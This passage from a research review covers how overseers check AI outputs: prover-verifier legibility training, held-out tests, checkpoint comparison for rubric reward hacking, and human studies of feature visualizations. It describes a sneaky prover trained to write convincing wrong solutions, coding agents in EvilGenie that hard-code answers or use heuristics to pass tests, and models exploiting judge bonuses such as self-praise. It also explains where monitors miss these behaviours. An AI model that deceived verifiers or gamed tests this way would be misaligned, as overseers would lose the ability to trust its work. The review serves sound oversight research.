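To calculate the reward, the team takes a batch of solutions that the prover wrote for one problem in one role. If V is the verifier's score for a solution, V′ is V minus the batch average. The reward is

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
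- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

Suppose the verifier scores four solutions 3, 2, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average of 1 gives V′ values of 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, the helpful role earns 2 for the first and −1 for the second, while the sneaky role would earn −2 and 1. Either role earns −1 for each of the last two solutions.

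This calculation requires the known answers so that a program can identify convincing wrong solutions, which are then used to train the next verifier.

OpenAI published several solutions to one of the problems, which asks how old Shawna's father is if Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna. Before the training, the model gave the right answer, 45, in two terse steps, writing Shawna's age as 3² without saying why. In the first round, the helpful prover restated each fact from the problem before using it, then calculated 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45.

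The sneaky prover's solution in the first round was almost the same, except that it gave 5 × 9 as 36. Anyone who checks the multiplication will catch this. Once such solutions are in the verifier's training data, the same trick earns a lower reward. In the third round, the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and the father 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to compare each step with the problem to find the mistake. But some late mistakes were still crude, such as one in another third-round sneaky solution that treated November as having 11 days.

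The team also tried a reward that gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't fit its role, but the verifier's resistance to sneaky solutions did not improve steadily. The two roles seemed to settle into different writing styles, so a verifier could recognize the style without learning to find errors. By contrast, with the reward described earlier, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly in the first round but hardly better than chance in the last.

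### What people could tell in 45 seconds

In the main human study, 75 paid reviewers made 15,983 judgments. Each reviewer saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, worked without a calculator or scratch paper, and never learned which of their judgments were right. The study used only problems for which a prover had produced both right and wrong solutions, which excluded about a third of the problems in each round.

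Reviewers judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, they did about as well as on the original model's solutions. The training therefore left solutions about as easy to check as they were at the start, but no easier, while the helpful prover learned to solve many more problems. This training used no human judgments, so what the prover learned from a small network carried over to people.

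The evidence about deliberately wrong solutions is weaker. In an earlier pilot, ten reviewers with a minute per solution caught most of the sneaky prover's mistakes, but they caught fewer in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed because reviewers saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice should have helped reviewers in later rounds, so of the two, only fatigue could explain the decline. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the rating of the worst portion stayed low. This is consistent with solutions that are sound except for one local mistake.

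Of the three overseer tasks, legibility training helps with judging quality. It probably doesn't help people notice optimization, since the final solutions look like ordinary worked answers. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different instructions, so training a legible model this way also teaches it to write convincing wrong solutions.

### What legibility costs

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Their method kept about half of the accuracy gained by training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

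The method also depends on the verifier's size. Training worked in much the same way when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. One answer to the problem about Shawna's father changed the ages into dollars and arrived at $385. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The team suspects that a very small verifier can't check the solutions at all, and that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. But the team did not tune the settings for each size, so these limits may not be fundamental.

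Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver for correctness, then a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers.

| Model | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
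| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues' study | 22.3% |

The tax disappeared almost completely. However, Kim and Lee point out that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of the gap between it and the new method.

Kim and Lee also argue that completeness shouldn't require the prover to solve every problem, since a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs on others. Their version only requires the verifier to accept correct solutions. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, the translator has to keep the wrong answer. In the theoretical version of the game, it also has to make that answer convincing, as the sneaky role does. To counter this in the version they trained, they subtracted points for a convincing translation of a wrong answer. They did not test the translations on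 people, so it is unclear whether readers would catch these errors.

A model can be accurate and still write legible reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the first part of a strong model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Among 12 strong models, the more accurate ones tended to score slightly lower on this measure (a correlation of −0.39). The two most accurate ranked 11th and 9th, but the next two ranked 1st and 3rd. The study had no human readers. It also used only problems that the strong models had solved, so its main measure shows how well the reasoning helps a weak model continue, not how well it exposes a mistake.

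All these versions of the game need training problems with known answers, which a program can already check without a human. The method would be most useful if legibility learned on such problems carried over to problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on varied problems might achieve this, but they used only one dataset and did not test the idea.

### Does it help to see the reasoning?

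Kirchner and colleagues' reviewers always saw a full solution, so their study can't show whether the reasoning helped. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students each judged eight answers to competition maths problems with the model's reasoning and eight without it. They were right 80.9% of the time with the reasoning and 83.6% without it. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which is too few to show that the reasoning did harm, but the result suggests that the reasoning added little for students who could check the answers themselves.

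The rest of the study used AI models as raters, which agreed moderately well with the students. Further training made answers more accurate but did not consistently make errors easier to detect. Before one model's preference training, showing raters its reasoning led them to reject 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without it. After that training, they rejected 60%.

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the reasoning in three ways: as numbered steps, in a more formal style, and in simpler language. On grade-school problems, every rewrite made the raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding information worked better, raising the raters' balanced accuracy by about 2 to 9 percentage points. For maths, a model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked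 the doubtful ones.

Layout may matter more to people than to AI raters, because people can lose their place in a long text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this on 125 undergraduates, who saw the same kind of solution in one of four formats.

| Format | Right verdicts | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
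|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown step by step, with coloured highlights | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column of figures is hard to interpret because each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one. A student who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The second column is better evidence because students couldn't find the wrong step just by rejecting a solution. The differences in time between plain text and the other formats were not statistically significant.

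A better layout doesn't require retraining the model, and like legibility training, it helps people judge quality. But the errors in these solutions came from a prepared set covering nine types, such as a wrong unit or a missing step. None came from a search for mistakes that people overlook, so the benefit might be smaller for an output optimized to convince.

### Tests the model never saw

An overseer can also use evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing an output looks. A developer can hide some of a program's tests from the model. A program written to pass the visible tests, without solving the problem, should fail some of the hidden ones.

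Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, measured how well this works. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each with a file of tests that the agent could read and edit. The agents were versions of Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI running on models from 2025. Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On nine problems the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, so they analysed those nine separately.

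On the other 145 problems, nine programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. A manual review found that two of the nine had the expected answers written into the code. Three used a heuristic, a partial method that works on many of the tests but doesn't solve the general problem. For example, a program might solve small inputs properly and always return 0 for large ones. The remaining four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one held-out test. Failing a held-out test was therefore a false alarm for cheating in four of the nine cases, although none of the nine programs fully worked.

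The held-out tests did not catch three other heuristics, all from Claude Code, which passed every visible and held-out test. The held-out tests were a random selection from the full set, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones.

Held-out tests are also limited by how many are run. If a wrong program fails on 5% of the inputs that a tester might choose, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten independent tests. A program that fails on 30% of inputs has about a 3% chance. Held-out tests are therefore much better at catching crude shortcuts than rare errors.

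Some of Claude Code's attempts to hard-code the answers failed even the visible tests. A developer who looks only for programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones would mistake these attempts for honest failures.

AI judges that read the code did better. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on these problems and missed no known case. But the researchers manually reviewed mainly the programs that a judge or another check had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so they may have missed a shortcut that escaped every check.

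Held-out tests measure whether a program works, so they mainly help overseers judge quality. A gap between visible and held-out results also helps overseers notice optimization, although the four honest attempts show that such a gap can have an innocent cause. Essays and medical advice usually have no equivalent test.

### Comparing early and late outputs

For such open-ended tasks, developers increasingly have an AI judge score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known quirks to such a judge to find out when a model starts to exploit them and how to detect this. The score in training was

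score = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, a fixed format, polite blessings and praise of the answer itself. The team trained a small language model on instruction-following and on health questions, with one feature at a time. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bonus. For example, a model trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health test, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without a bonus.

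Overseers can find suspicious patterns by comparing outputs from different checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. For example, a single health answer that ends by claiming to have met the user's needs isn't suspicious, but it becomes so if many high-scoring answers late in training end that way and early answers did not. In an earlier example, Ban and colleagues detected a drift towards photographic realism by comparing each picture with the original generator's.

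Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to make such comparisons. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not the bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, measured how common it was and estimated when it had spread. The agent found the shortcut in all six runs. The better of its two versions misestimated the timing by a total of 120 training steps, 82 of them in one run where the shortcut had spread gradually.

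Two simpler monitors, which judged each checkpoint separately, missed the shortcut in three of the six runs. They also read only 48 answers per run and couldn't calculate statistics, so judging checkpoints separately may not be the only reason they did worse. General-purpose coding agents with access to the full record also found all six shortcuts, but dated them less accurately. Every run contained a shortcut, so the test couldn't measure how often the monitors raise false alarms.

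People can take over the checking once they know what to look for. Five of the researchers rated how visible the shortcut was in 120 answers, using a three-point scale and without knowing when in training each answer came from. Pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on average. But they had been given a description of the shortcut, so this doesn't test whether people could have discovered it by comparing the answers themselves.

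Comparing checkpoints helps an overseer notice optimization. It can also help predict the score, because a feature that spreads during training is probably one the judge rewards. But useful features spread during training too, so the comparison doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, and someone still has to judge that.

The earlier checkpoint must also date from before the shortcut spread. Shortcuts that tended to appear in good answers from the start generally spread sooner, although this pattern is based on only six runs. On the health questions, polite blessings were common among high-scoring answers by about step 68, while self-praise did not become common until about step 460. An overseer who compared answers from steps 100 and 400 would have found the blessings in both.

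## Do images synthesized to explain a network help people predict it?

Legibility training and held-out tests help people check what a network has produced. Researchers also try to show people how a network works inside, so that they can predict what it will do with untested inputs. For networks that process images, a popular tool is the feature visualization, an image synthesized to strongly activate a chosen unit. If a unit's visualization is full of feathers, a person might expect bird photographs to activate that unit.

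A feature visualization is an output optimized against a learned scorer, which here is the unit being visualized. People use it to predict the unit's activation on other images, not to decide whether to accept the visualization itself. Since 2020, several teams have measured how well people make these predictions, often comparing feature visualizations with ordinary photographs.

### How researchers make a feature visualization

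The basic procedure is a gradient search like the one that produces fooling images. It starts from random noise and raises the unit's activation step by step. In most of the experiments below, a unit is a channel, which applies the same filter at every position in the image, and its activation is the average over those positions.

Researchers synthesize images to explain a unit because the photographs that activate it most, though simpler to obtain, also show irrelevant features. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a feather unit. The photographs that activate it mostly show birds, so they also contain beaks, claws and greenery, and a viewer can't easily tell which feature activates the unit. A synthetic image should contain only what raises the activation.

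Without further constraints, however, the search produces noisy images that resemble adversarial ones, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, point out. If the unit is the one for a label such as "white shark", the result is a fooling image. The best-known remedy comes from a 2017 article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, whose method adds constraints to the search:

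- The program describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad areas of light and dark to fine grain, and boosts the broad waves. Large shapes then emerge more easily than fine noise.
- At each step, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before it measures the activation. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place is no longer much use.
- When researchers want several images for one unit, the program also rewards differences between them, because some units respond to several unrelated things.

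Fel and colleagues write the first two constraints as

maximize over z: E[ a( τ( F⁻¹(w · z) ) ) ]

Here z is the list of waves in the image, w is the boost for each wave, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. τ is the random shift or rotation, a is the unit's activation, and E is the average over many shifts and rotations.

These constraints lower the activation the search reaches. In one test on the output units of a recent network, images from Olah's method had an average activation of 3.2 with random shifts and rotations and 12.4 without them, but the images made without them were less like real photographs. A picture that people can read is therefore not the one that activates the unit most, and it is readable partly because of the constraints. Some methods search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. Their results look realistic, but it is hard to know how much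 of what they show comes from the generator.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that, even with the constraints, synthetic images usually activated a unit about ten times as strongly as the most effective photographs. When they stopped the search once the synthetic images activated the unit as strongly as the photographs did, the images had little colour contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

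### Synthetic images against photographs

Borowski and colleagues were the first to test whether feature visualizations help people predict what activates units in the middle of a network, in this case the classifier GoogLeNet. In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit on one side of the screen and nine that activated it as little as possible on the other. They then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activated the unit; the other activated it as little as possible. The reference images were all synthetic in one condition and all photographs in another, and a third condition had no reference images. Participants had unlimited time and learned the right answer after each trial.

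The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with such networks, and covered 45 units. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance (50%) with no references. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The team had included photographs only as a simple baseline and did not expect them to help more than the synthetic images.

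The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and covered 80 units. With the same layout, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than non-experts.

Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, since the predictions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how units respond to natural images. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether synthetic images would be more useful for predicting a network's response to unusual inputs, such as adversarial images.

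Critics had also suspected that researchers publish only their clearest visualizations. The first experiment included nine units chosen for their clarity, and participants did slightly better on these than on the 36 chosen at random. The difference was too small to suggest that published examples are very misleading about how much the images help people predict the network.

Photographs weren't better for every unit. For one unit, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. With ten answers per unit, some of this variation could be chance, but it suggests that the two kinds of reference can complement each other.

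*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that GoogLeNet processes synthetic and natural images very differently in most of its layers, which may explain the overall advantage of photographs.

Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy in order to estimate how helpful the images could be at best. They admitted that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and didn't know how the participants had done it. Some participants explained that the weakly activating references could make it obvious which photograph to reject, leaving the other as the answer.

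### Covering part of a photograph

A rough idea of what a unit detects is often enough to choose correctly between two different photographs. Someone who thinks a unit detects dogs, when it actually detects dogs' eyes, will still usually pick the right one. Synthetic images are supposed to give people more precise knowledge by separating the eyes from the rest of the dog.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with a harder task. They started with a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about a sixth of the picture. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. To do this reliably, they needed to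 know which part of the picture activated the unit.

The experiment covered 18 units and had 50 online participants for each kind of reference. Participants saw nine strongly activating images and no weakly activating ones, and got no feedback after the practice trials.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs | 66% |
| Synthetic images and photographs together | 66–67% |
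| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference was significantly better than none, but no kind was significantly better than another. The supposed advantage of synthetic images did not appear, even in a task designed to reveal it. Photographs had no advantage either, which suggests that they led in the earlier task because they helped people recognize a kind of picture, not because they gave people more precise knowledge of the unit.

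Participants without references did better than chance, probably because they could guess that covering a dog matters more than covering the sky. The researchers tested simple rules of this kind. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied area. People who saw synthetic images therefore did only about four percentage points better than rules that use no information about the unit.

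Inattention is unlikely to explain the low scores. Two of the researchers who designed the experiment did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The fixed-size square is a more plausible limitation, because it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. People also tended to do worse on trials where the two copies differed little in their activation.

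### Are larger networks easier to predict?

There were reasons to hope that newer networks would be easier for people to understand. A larger network has more units, so it might not need to use one unit for several unrelated features. Networks trained on more pictures also tend to make decisions more like people's.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine networks with the two-photograph task and 18 reference images. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and two were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. The team tested 84 randomly chosen units in each network, and 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 people took part in the whole project.

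With photographs as references, people averaged about 80% accuracy on each of the nine networks, and most differences between networks were not significant. None was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. With synthetic images, people did worse on every network tested this way, and they tended to score lower on the more accurate classifiers. The team tested self-attention networks only with photographs. A published method for visualizing these networks' units added large-scale noise while optimizing the images, and the pictures became unintelligible when the team removed this step.

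Synthetic images helped people predict the one robust network in the study substantially more than they helped with an ordinary network of the same design. This fits the earlier finding that people more easily recognize images optimized against robust networks. But photographs helped much more than synthetic images, even for the robust network.

The team also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They kept the same references but replaced the two photographs in the middle with less extreme ones. The strongly activating photograph now came from the 99th percentile, so about 1% of photographs activated the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply with both kinds of reference, and was close to chance with synthetic images. Synthetic images thus helped people recognize a unit's most extreme inputs, but hardly helped with photographs at the 99th percentile.

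The test would be unfair if units responded to one thing at their highest activations and to something else just below them. The researchers found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme values. They took this as a sign that the harder photographs tested the same behaviour.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. High-confidence answers were more often right for almost all the networks with photographs, but for two networks at most with synthetic images. People who rely on a synthetic image may therefore have no good way to tell which of their predictions to trust.

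Human tests of this kind are expensive. The team estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and it published its data to help others develop automatic measures. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes one such measure and judges it against human accuracy on this kind of task. Flaws in the human task can carry over to any measure validated against it.

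### Methods that promise clearer images

These experiments tested Olah's method or versions of it, and newer methods might do better. Fel and colleagues developed one called MACO for deeper networks, where Olah's method produces images with much more fine grain than photographs have. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets the strengths to their average in real photographs and searches only over the phases, which people rely on more to recognize objects.

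Fel and colleagues tested whether this helps people by using the covering task with three networks. They recruited 191 people and analysed results from 174, excluding those who did significantly worse than chance. One group saw images from Olah's method, one saw MACO images, one saw MACO images with a mask hiding the areas the search had hardly changed, and one saw no reference images.

Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group shown images from Olah's method and the group shown no references. Compared with no references, MACO images multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it. A person who would be right 60% of the time without references would be right about 79% of the time with the unmasked MACO images. Olah's method was not significantly better than showing no references.

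This study measured whether people could predict the network, but its units were unusually easy to interpret because each was an output unit for a named category, such as "peacock", "hot dog" or "broccoli". A participant who recognized broccoli in the synthetic image only had to choose the copy in which the broccoli was still visible. The word "broccoli" might have helped just as much as the image. Units in the middle of a network have no such names, and people need pictures most for those units. The study also had no group that saw photographs, so it can't show whether MACO overcomes the disadvantage that Borowski and colleagues found.

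A pilot for the study shows that the task's difficulty depends heavily on where the squares are placed. Fel and colleagues first placed them as in the 2021 experiment, and people who saw no references were right 83% of the time. The less harmful square was often on the background, which made the answer easy to guess. In the main study, they put that square on a different object from the other square or on a different part of the same object.

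*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the synthetic image until the activations in several layers of the network follow roughly the same distribution as they do for a set of real pictures, instead of making a unit's activation as high as possible. For an output unit, the real pictures are photographs of the category. For a unit deeper in the network, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.

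This discourages the repetitive patterns common in feature visualizations. If photographs of a dog usually contain two ears, an image with twenty ears will produce too many high activations. For units inside the network, the program also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, so that the grass behind a bird, for example, doesn't appear in the picture for a beak unit.

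The resulting images look much more like the intended objects. The team's user study, with 58 participants, measured how well the images matched a word or a picture, but didn't test whether people could use them to predict the network's behavior. A good match is also less surprising with this method than with others, because its targets come from photographs of the same thing. If an image resembles those photographs, people may learn little from it that they couldn't learn from the photographs themselves.

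### Solving the task by elimination

Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they found the right photograph by rejecting the wrong one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can do with this strategy. In one example, the weakly activating references show corn, and so does one of the two photographs participants choose between. Participants can conclude that the unit doesn't detect corn and pick the other photograph without knowing what the unit does detect.

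The control experiment used trials from the 2023 study of nine networks, with photographs as references. It kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. These mid-range photographs should show almost nothing about what activates the unit. If the original task measured only people's understanding of what a unit detects, accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

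| Network | Accuracy in 2023, informative references | Accuracy in 2026, uninformative references | Participants in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% (95% interval 58.1–62.0%) | 62 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% (95% interval 51.3–55.9%) | 46 |

Participants did better than chance for both networks, and by more for ResNet-50, so raw scores are hard to compare between networks. Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's new baseline from its 2023 score. This reversed the ranking, with ResNet-50 about 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 27.

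The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 starts from a higher baseline, so it has less room for improvement. The correction for guessing used for the fooling images divides the gain by the room available, and gives

ResNet-50: (83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) ≈ 57%

ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) ≈ 57%

The two networks are equally easy to predict on this measure, so the control is stronger evidence that the original ranking was unreliable than that it should be reversed.

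The control may also understate how much elimination helps. Its participants saw nine unrelated photographs presented as examples of what activates the unit. Some probably looked for a pattern and were misled, and people who ignored the photographs might have scored higher. But photographs from the middle of the range may still contain a little information about the unit.

Elimination helps only when one of the options resembles a known bad example. It arguably still draws on real knowledge about the unit, such as that it doesn't respond to corn. But as with the foils for fooling images, an easily rejected wrong answer makes people's knowledge look more precise than it is. An overseer who wants to know whether a single new photograph will activate a unit has no wrong answer to reject.

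### Which earlier findings does the control weaken?

The control applies most directly to experiments that showed participants weakly activating references, including the 2023 study and the main conditions of Borowski and colleagues' experiments. Their scores of 72% to 92% still show that people can choose between extreme photographs, but people understand what activates a unit less well than these scores suggest. Participants were close to chance in Borowski and colleagues' condition without any references, but this doesn't rule out elimination, because removing all the references also removed the weakly activating ones.

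The 2023 study's comparison of networks is also weaker, because elimination may help more with some networks than with others. Colin and colleagues ran the control for only two of the nine networks, so the right baseline for the other seven is unknown. Larger networks may still be no easier to predict, but similar raw scores are no longer good evidence of that.

Photographs probably still help people more than synthetic images do, though the advantage may be smaller than it seemed. In the synthetic condition, the weakly activating references were synthetic too. People can presumably reject a photograph of corn more easily after seeing photographs of corn than after seeing strange synthetic patterns, so elimination may have helped them more in the photograph condition. Colin and colleagues didn't run the control with synthetic references, which would have tested this directly.

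Borowski and colleagues' simplest layout offers a partial check, since participants saw one strongly activating image and nothing that would let them answer by elimination. They still did better with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (64%), but the 9-point lead was smaller than the 19-point lead in the same experiment's full layout. Elimination may explain some of the difference, but the full layout also had more strongly activating images, so it isn't clear how much. Both scores were above chance, which is good evidence that synthetic images tell people something about a unit.

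The covering experiments are less affected, because they showed participants no weakly activating references and both included a group that saw no references. They also produced the least encouraging results for Olah's method, which raised accuracy by about seven points in 2021 and had no significant effect in Fel and colleagues' study.

### Pointing and describing instead of choosing

Colin and colleagues also designed two tasks without a wrong option to reject. In both, participants first saw a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps marking the important areas in those photographs. In one task, they then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to appear. In the other, they described the feature in their own words.

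A single unit can respond to several unrelated things, so the team instead used features found by sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks trained to break a network's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people about features of six self-attention networks. Two of these networks had learned from labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images, with or without captions, and then adapt to many tasks.

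For the clicks, a score of 50 meant that the chosen spot had average activation, and 100 meant it had the strongest. The median was 86 for the larger of the two networks trained on labels and between 71 and 80 for the foundation models, which were all about the same size as that network. The smaller network trained on labels scored 80, about the same as the best two foundation models. Training on labels therefore gave better results among networks of similar size, but only one network trained on labels was in that comparison.

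People did better on networks whose features were concentrated in small areas of the picture (a correlation of 0.91). This makes sense, since a feature that covers an ear is easier to point to than one spread over the whole scene. People's performance did not correlate significantly with the networks' accuracy at classifying images, but six networks are too few to rule out a correlation.

Colin and colleagues argue that people need real understanding to do well on these tasks because there is nothing to eliminate. But someone without that understanding could probably score above 50 on the clicking task by always clicking on the main object, since many features are parts of objects, just as people without references beat chance in the covering task.

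An AI model compared each description with patches of the photographs that activated the feature. This measures whether a description fits the pictures, and only indirectly whether it would help anyone predict the network. The team also measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

Participants were most confident in their descriptions for the foundation model DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 came last of the six networks for clicks and for agreement between descriptions. The six networks' average ratings were close, so the order could easily have been different. But the mismatch fits the 2023 finding that people who used synthetic images were often no more accurate when they felt sure.

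These tasks can't show whether the synthetic image contributed anything, because every participant also saw photographs and heatmaps, and no comparison group saw only those. The best evidence on combining references still comes from the 2021 covering task, where people who saw both synthetic images and photographs did no better than people who saw only one kind.

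## Can a feature visualization look meaningful and still mislead?

A feature visualization that clearly shows feathers is only one picture that activates its unit very strongly. To predict how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, a viewer has to assume that pictures with fewer feathers activate it less and that nothing else activates it much. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that a unit's strongest input guarantees almost nothing about how the unit responds to other inputs, unless the viewer already knows a lot about the network.

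### One peak, many functions

Suppose a unit responds to a single property of a picture, such as how orange it is on a scale from 0 to 1. A search finds that a completely orange picture activates the unit most and a picture without any orange activates it least. Both of these units fit that finding:

| Orange in the picture | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
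| Activation of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A half-orange picture doesn't activate unit A but fully activates unit B. A viewer who has seen only the two extreme pictures can't tell which unit this is. Guessing 0.5 for every picture keeps the error to 0.5 at most, but the viewer could do that without seeing any pictures, just by knowing the activation range. For the half-orange picture, any other guess risks a larger error. A guess of 0.8, for example, is off by 0.8 if the unit is A.

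Both units are ordinary in that more orange never lowers the activation, and a neural network can reproduce their graphs exactly because they consist of straight lines. A real picture also has far more than one property that can vary, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values.

### What a viewer could infer

Geirhos and colleagues gave their imaginary viewer more information than a real visualization provides: the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and both activation values. They asked whether any way of using this information could guarantee good predictions of the activation for new inputs. They considered predicting the exact value, the value to within a chosen error, and only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

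| What the viewer already knows about the unit | What the two extreme inputs guarantee about other inputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | Nothing beyond the range of activations |
| Its graph consists of straight pieces | Nothing beyond the range |
| Raising the input values never lowers the activation, or never raises it | Nothing beyond the range |
| Its graph is bowl-shaped (convex) | Not which extreme is closer, and no error limit below a quarter of the range |
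| Its activation never changes faster than a known limit | Which extreme is closer, but only if the limit is low |
| Its activation is a weighted sum of several input values, plus a constant | Sometimes everything, sometimes not even which extreme is closer |
| Its activation is a straight line in a single input value, or never changes | Everything |

"Nothing" has a precise meaning here. Take any unit f and any method D for turning the extreme inputs and their activations into predictions. There is then another unit f′ of the same kind, with the same extremes, for which the method fails badly on at least one input x:

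|f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

Always guessing the middle of the range does at least as well as this. Training doesn't remove the problem, because the result also holds for networks that minimize their average error on some dataset.

The most interesting assumption is the limit on how fast the activation can change. Units A and B both have a maximum slope of 2. If the viewer knew that the slope never exceeded 1, the activation would have to rise in a straight line from 0 to 1, so a half-orange picture would give 0.5. In general, the guarantee disappears once the permitted slope is at least twice the average slope between the two extremes. Robust networks tend to change their output more slowly, so their visualizations should be more reliable in principle. But a viewer would need to know the limit for the particular unit, and that limit would have to be very low.

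Even when a unit computes only a weighted sum of pixels, the images that most and least activate it may not show how it responds to other images. In a two-pixel picture, a unit might reach its highest activation when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and its lowest when the colours are swapped. Its activation could equal the brightness of the first pixel or the darkness of the second. If both pixels are white, the activation is at its maximum in the first case and its minimum in the second.

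The photographs that activate a unit most strongly have the same theoretical weakness, because two simple functions can share their ten highest peaks and still differ a lot, even near those peaks.

### How GoogLeNet handles cats and pictures of "cat"

Visualizations can provably mislead. To test whether they do in a real network, Geirhos and colleagues compared how GoogLeNet processes visualizations and photographs. They used the units in its last layer because each has a known label. A good visualization of the "cat" unit should contain things like paws and ears, so it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat.

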